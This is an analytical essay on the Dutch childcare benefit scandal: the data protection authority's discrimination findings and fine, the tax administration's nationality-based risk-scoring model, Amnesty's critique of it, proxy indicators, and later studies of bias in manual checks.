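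These uses were therefore unlawful. To decide whether they were also improper, which here means discriminatory, the AP applied a second test with four conditions:

1. The people compared are in similar situations.
2. The organisation treats them differently.
3. The difference puts some of them at a disadvantage.
4. There is no reasonable and objective justification for it.

A greater chance of being checked was enough of a disadvantage, so the AP did not have to prove that anyone had lost money. The administration had to justify the difference. The AP applied this test to the risk model and the fraud investigations, and both failed. It did not apply the test to the stored second nationalities.

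For queries made after a tip, the AP's comparison is strange. The AP compared the parents in a query with all other applicants, and held that the parents in the query were worse off because staff used their nationality to judge how homogeneous the group was. But those parents were in the query because of a tip about their childminding agency or nursery. Comparing a mostly Turkish-Dutch group with a mostly Dutch group, both under suspicion, would have been more relevant, but the AP had no data for that.

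The AP judged the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches most harshly. Because each search singled out one nationality, the AP required "very weighty reasons" to justify it, a standard from the European Court of Human Rights. It found none and called the searches extremely improper. The case law the AP cites applies this standard to any difference in treatment based on nationality, so the AP could have applied it to the risk model too. The outcome would have been the same, since the model had already failed the easier test.

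### The apology, the fine and the prosecution decision

Van Huffelen accepted the findings and apologised in her letter to the Tweede Kamer on 17 July 2020. She said that the AP had not examined what happened to individual parents and that she did not know either. But she wrote that people with a foreign nationality, including dual nationals, had been more likely to get a manual check than people who were only Dutch. She explained in the same letter that the risk model counted dual nationals as Dutch, so for them this could apply only to the fraud investigations.

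Sixteen months later, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the data, a total of €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November. Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that the AP had started with €750,000 for each violation, the maximum of its third category of fines. It then raised the fines for the two discriminatory uses to €1 million each, the maximum of the fourth category.

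| Use of nationality | Period covered by the fine | Found discriminatory | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing second nationalities of Dutch citizens | January 2016 to June 2020 | No | €750,000 |
| Risk model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Yes | €1 million |
| Fraud investigations | January 2016 to February 2019 | Yes | €1 million |

In setting the fine, the AP considered how long the violations had lasted and how many people they affected. It also held the administration's incorrect answers in 2017 against it as a failure to cooperate. The fine covers nothing before 2016, when the AP gained a general power to impose fines. It therefore excludes the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches of early 2014, which the AP had condemned in the strongest terms. Van Huffelen called the fine very painful and did not contest it.

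In May 2020 the finance ministry had also reported its own tax administration to the public prosecution service on suspicion of offences that included discrimination by officials in the course of their work. Van Huffelen had told parliament that a breach of the GDPR is an administrative violation, and that prosecutors and ultimately the courts would have to apply different criteria to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. No prosecution followed, and in 2022 an appeal court refused to order one.

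## The childcare benefit risk model and Amnesty's "Xenophobic Machines"

The risk-classification model was the other practice the AP found discriminatory. It scored applications, whereas the fraud team started from tips about childcare businesses. The Benefits division ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, shortly before paying out childcare and housing benefit, and used the scores to decide which new applications and changes its staff would check by hand. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, so staff could check only a small share.

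### From old cases to a risk score

The division trained the model on applications that staff had already checked and found correct or incorrect. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. Staff chose the model's indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. The software then calculated how strongly each indicator was associated with errors, and at what value that association began. In a letter of 26 November to the Tweede Kamer, the finance ministry gave the example of a threshold of 10 kilometres between home and nursery (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). It added that paying only a small personal contribution often raised the score a lot, because staff had found more errors in such applications.

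Each round of training produced a scorecard, which listed several dozen indicators and the points for each. Some indicator values lowered the total. The software applied the scorecard to every application that month and expressed the result as a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

Staff manually checked the cases with the highest scores, but accounts differ on how many. The AP reports that staff received the 100 highest-scoring cases, but also that the division in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then worked down. According to the ministry, the number depended on how much time staff had. The Ministerie van Financiën's undated *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* lists 26,054 childcare checks from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 370 a month, so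 100 cannot have been the limit throughout.

Employees who received a case saw neither the score nor the indicators behind it. They checked whether the application met the legal conditions and usually asked the parent for documents. Meanwhile, new applicants got no money, sometimes for months. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

### Dutch or not Dutch

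One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the risk score. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The AP found the indicator in documents from March 2016 until October 2018. The administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but nobody had documented the model's earlier training.

Dual nationality was not an indicator, although some press accounts say it was. The 173 Turkish-Dutch parents in the Eindhoven case would have scored the same on nationality as parents who were only Dutch.

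Nationality could determine who got checked, even though it could never produce a high score on its own, as the administration stressed. The invented scorecard below has far fewer indicators than the real one and uses simple addition in place of the model's calculations. In this example, staff have time to check two of the four applications.

| Invented applicant | Small personal contribution (30) | Nursery over 10 km away (20) | No partner (15) | Not Dutch (10) | Total |
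|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 65 |
| Bilal | 30 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| Carla | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| David | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Staff check Anna and Bilal. Without the nationality indicator, Bilal would drop to 45 points and staff would check Carla instead. The indicator makes no difference to Anna, who is well above the cut-off, or to David, who is far below it. It matters for people close to the cut-off, and because the cut-off moved with the number of staff available, there was always someone close to it.

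The Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the government sent to parliament in April 2022, plays this down. It argues that a person the model selected would probably still have been in the highest risk group if one characteristic had been different, because selected applicants differed from the rest on many indicators at once. But this compares averages, which reveal little about the people near the cut-off. The same analysis states that nobody can isolate the effect of a single indicator, since the indicators influenced each other. If so, the ministry can't know how many people would have avoided selection if their nationality had been different.

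The indicator gradually lost weight as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The ministry suggested that clearer information, including in other languages, may have helped applicants avoid mistakes. In October 2018 the division dropped the indicator for childcare benefit because it no longer helped predict errors. It stayed in use until April 2019 for housing benefit, which the AP did not investigate.

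### Amnesty's case against the model

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* appeared in October 2021, 15 months after the AP's report, and drew on it heavily. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. It argues that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling, that the self-learning system changed its own workings without explicit instructions from programmers, and that the system's opacity left parents unable to defend themselves. It also warns that a seemingly neutral characteristic can act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity if it correlates with either.

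Amnesty infers from the nationality indicator that its designers thought people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. The ministry's letter a month later partly supports this. The ministry attributed the indicator to the "Bulgarian fraud" and to the staff's experience that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The second reason is less hostile, but in both cases the ministry held all foreign applicants accountable for what some had done. The Bulgarian fraud was an especially weak argument because it had not involved childcare benefit. The deputy ombudsman had questioned the indicator as early as 2013, and concluded after an explanation from the division that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

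It is less certain whether this was racial profiling. Amnesty treats distinguishing by nationality in the search for suspects as distinguishing by ethnicity. The AP found discrimination by nationality, but did not accept that nationality by itself reveals ethnic origin. The indicator fits Amnesty's description imperfectly, since it raised the score of a white Briton but not that of a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents. But many of the people it affected belonged to ethnic minorities, and a rule can disadvantage a group without affecting every member.

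Amnesty also describes the model as a system for detecting fraud, whereas the division used it to estimate the risk of errors. But the division did not fully separate fraud from error. In a second letter, dated 8 December, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) disclosed that staff had trained the first version partly on cases from the forerunner of the FSV fraud register.

### What the model learned

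Staff chose the model's candidate indicators, supplied the examples and removed indicators that had stopped working. The software set the weights and thresholds. Amnesty describes self-learning as the ability to learn "independently and autonomously" from experience, which overstates how independent this model was.

The training examples were a greater problem. After the first version, the division also trained the model on applications that the model itself had selected. This can reinforce the model's earlier patterns of selection, just as extra checks on foreign taxpayers could seem to justify themselves. The division added some randomly chosen applications, which helps against this, but the ministry did not say how many. For the nationality indicator, at least, training had the opposite effect and reduced its weight.

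Even a perfect random sample could have included claims marked as incorrect only because of paperwork problems. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. The ministry acknowledged that staff sometimes wrongly corrected a claim because they had not properly recorded the documents a parent sent in. If, as seems likely, such cases went into the training data as incorrect applications, the model learned partly to recognise parents who had trouble with paperwork or with the division.

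### A hidden scorecard

Amnesty calls the model a black box because users could not see what lay behind a score. This was true for the staff who checked applications, but the division's data analysts had scorecards. The AP could see from these which indicators the model used and when nationality stopped being one of them. The division had much of this information but hid it from staff and parents.

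A parent who received a request for documents could not have known that nationality had contributed to it. Parliament got an overview only after Amnesty's report, when MPs demanded that the government publish the model. The ministry then released more than seventy documents but could not guarantee that they were complete.

Its explanations were not reliable either. The December letter told parliament that the fraud team's investigations had not used the model. Four months later, after questions from the media, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) corrected this in another letter. A screening team had added risk scores to its assessments of possible fraud and could pass them on to people working on the fraud team's cases. The AP's July 2020 report on the administration, which is part of the ministry, had already included a statement from the administration that the fraud team used the scores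 to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications.

The division had also used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies and to decide whether to look into people named in connection with terrorist financing. A nationality indicator in childcare benefit could therefore have effects unrelated to childcare. PwC later found that using the scores in these partnerships had not directly led the division to correct or stop benefits.

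### Nationality by other means

The evidence that has emerged since 2021 supports Amnesty's warning about proxies better than any other part of its argument. The model also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which the division's documentation described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of the number was 2 years among people selected for childcare checks and 28 years among all recipients. A Dutch citizen who had immigrated recently could therefore get a higher score for having a recent number, even though the nationality indicator treated that person as Dutch.

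The AP's report on nationality had not covered this indicator. The ministry told the AP about the indicator in April 2022 and wrote that it could be linked to nationality. The benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, was blunter in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which refers to the indicator's "discriminatory effect".

The division removed the nationality indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018, but this changed little. The model still selected foreigners far more often than their share of applicants would suggest. In a snapshot from one month in 2019, 21 per cent of the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5 per cent of the rest. The share was also 21 per cent among the people staff checked from 2015 to 2019, though this figure measures something slightly different, since not every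 high score led to a check.

The citizen service number is only one possible explanation. In the 2019 snapshot, 87 per cent of the top 1,000 were single and 82 per cent had a family income below €20,000, compared with 14 and 7 per cent of the others. The government argued that this was partly demographic, since people with low incomes receive the highest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. That is a reason to check their claims early, but it does not show that the model treated foreign and Dutch parents with the same income and family situation alike. The ministry conceded in November 2021 that it could not rule out bias.

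### The demand for a ban

Amnesty wants the state to ban nationality, ethnicity and their proxies from risk scoring in the search for suspects. It also wants a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that have legal effects, affect people's rights or have a major impact on society. The government did not adopt such a ban in its letters, but replied that the division no longer used any self-learning models. It said the division was testing a replacement with fixed criteria, which would let staff see why they had received a case and tell the applicant. In April 2022 it stated that the division should never have used the old model in this form.

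Dienst Toeslagen still defends risk selection in general, because it cannot check every application by hand. That is a fair objection to banning all selection, which Amnesty did not ask for. Deciding what counts as a proxy is harder. The benefit depends by law on income, which correlates with descent, so a strict ban on proxies could exclude information the office needs. A ban on using the age of the citizen service number would be much easier to justify, since that age is not used to calculate the benefit. In May 2026 a commission advised halting data-driven fraud profiling.

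Amnesty also demanded compensation for the discrimination itself for every parent the model had selected partly because of nationality. Between 2014 and 2019, about 4,000 people without Dutch nationality had their childcare benefit checked after the model selected them, and about 17,000 had their housing benefit checked. In December 2024 the office still considered the question of compensation open.

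### What a check led to

Staff stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of the childcare checks, reduced it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. These parents were due an average of €9,971 before the check and about €4,500 less afterwards. In 3,085 of the 26,054 cases the parent later received the label "intent or gross negligence", which could bar them from a personal repayment plan.

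The high share of reductions does not prove that the model was good at finding mistakes. In 7,946 cases the parent sent no documents in reply to the division's letter, and staff could stop a benefit for that reason without establishing that the claim was wrong. The results are also not broken down by nationality.

In a 2024 study, Dienst Toeslagen examined whether staff had treated these applicants more harshly than people selected in other ways. For childcare benefit, employees who had not handled the original cases compared 600 files selected by the model with 600 selected by a procedure called "high benefit, high risk", or HotHor, which picked out claims above a certain amount. Two professors reviewed the design and results. Staff had treated the two groups in broadly similar ways. They marked people selected by the model for manual handling of all future changes more often (233 times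 against 186), but they also phoned them more often and sent them more reminders.

The office said it had found no indications of harsher treatment. However, the study could not show whether the model's group lost the benefit more often, because the researchers had drawn the same number of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased claims from each group. Parents in both groups were also treated badly. Staff were supposed to send a reminder before stopping a benefit, but among parents who had not fully answered the first letter, only 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the HotHor group got one.

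The researchers also found no reference to nationality in any of the files. They inferred that it had played no role in the manual checks, but the lack of references is not enough to show this. The AP had established that staff looked at an applicant's nationality on their screens during these checks, and staff who were influenced by it would not necessarily have written that down.

### Victims of foreign descent

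Statistics Netherlands and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights both established that parents of foreign descent were more often victims of the scandal, according to *Onderzoek*, a news report by van Arendonk (2026) for the Nationale Onderwijsgids. Surinamese and Caribbean Dutch people were hit particularly hard.

The nationality indicator does not explain that last finding well, because it did not count against Dutch citizens. Their losses must have had other causes, possibly including the fraud team's choice of childcare businesses, other indicators in the model, or low incomes and single parenthood combined with the all-or-nothing rule. A higher share of victims shows that the system as a whole harmed these groups more, but not which part was responsible.

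In June 2026, seven people closely involved in assessing the parents told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 of them as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Each of these parents had received €30,000 or more. The ministry did not explicitly dispute the claim, but replied that nobody could draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. It has no plans to reassess them or to reclaim the money.

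Wrongful recognition can distort any comparison that counts people as victims because the state recognised them. If the wrongly recognised parents have the same mix of backgrounds as the other recognised parents, the gap between groups does not change. If people of foreign descent are overrepresented among them, the comparison overstates the gap, and if they are underrepresented, it understates it. Hart van Nederland's summary gives no breakdown by descent, so the finding weakens such comparisons without showing the direction of any error. The same goes for the ministry's figure that 4,451 of the 20,022 people selected for childcare checks were recognised victims. The figures on who was selected are not affected, since they come from the division's own record of its checks.

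### The surname study of 2026

On 7 December 2026 the government sent parliament a letter about a new study, Dienst Toeslagen's *Onderzoek HotHor bias* (2026). Van Arendonk reports that the researchers examined 1,400 files of families whom the office had selected for an extra check. They used surnames instead of nationality or country of birth so they could also detect discrimination against the Dutch-born children and grandchildren of immigrants, a group the nationality indicator had missed.

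Families with a Turkish or Moroccan background faced additional checks more often. According to the study, this may be because the information needed to calculate their benefit was more often missing, and because more of them were self-employed, with varying incomes. The study did not fully establish the cause. State Secretary Eerenberg told parliament that there were no indications of discrimination but called the differences undesirable. He expects fewer errors and checks after 2029, when childcare support is due to stop depending on income.

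A finding of "no indications of discrimination" is weaker than it sounds when part of the difference remains unexplained. Both reasons are plausible, and neither requires anyone to have acted on a parent's descent. But a rule that leads to more checks on the self-employed can still disadvantage one group, and the office would then have to justify the rule.

The study also does not refute the earlier findings. It did not examine the benefits scandal, and HotHor did not use the model's risk scores. The researchers had also wanted to include Surinamese and Antillean families, but their surnames were too similar to Dutch ones, so the study has no results for the groups that the earlier research had found to be hit hardest.
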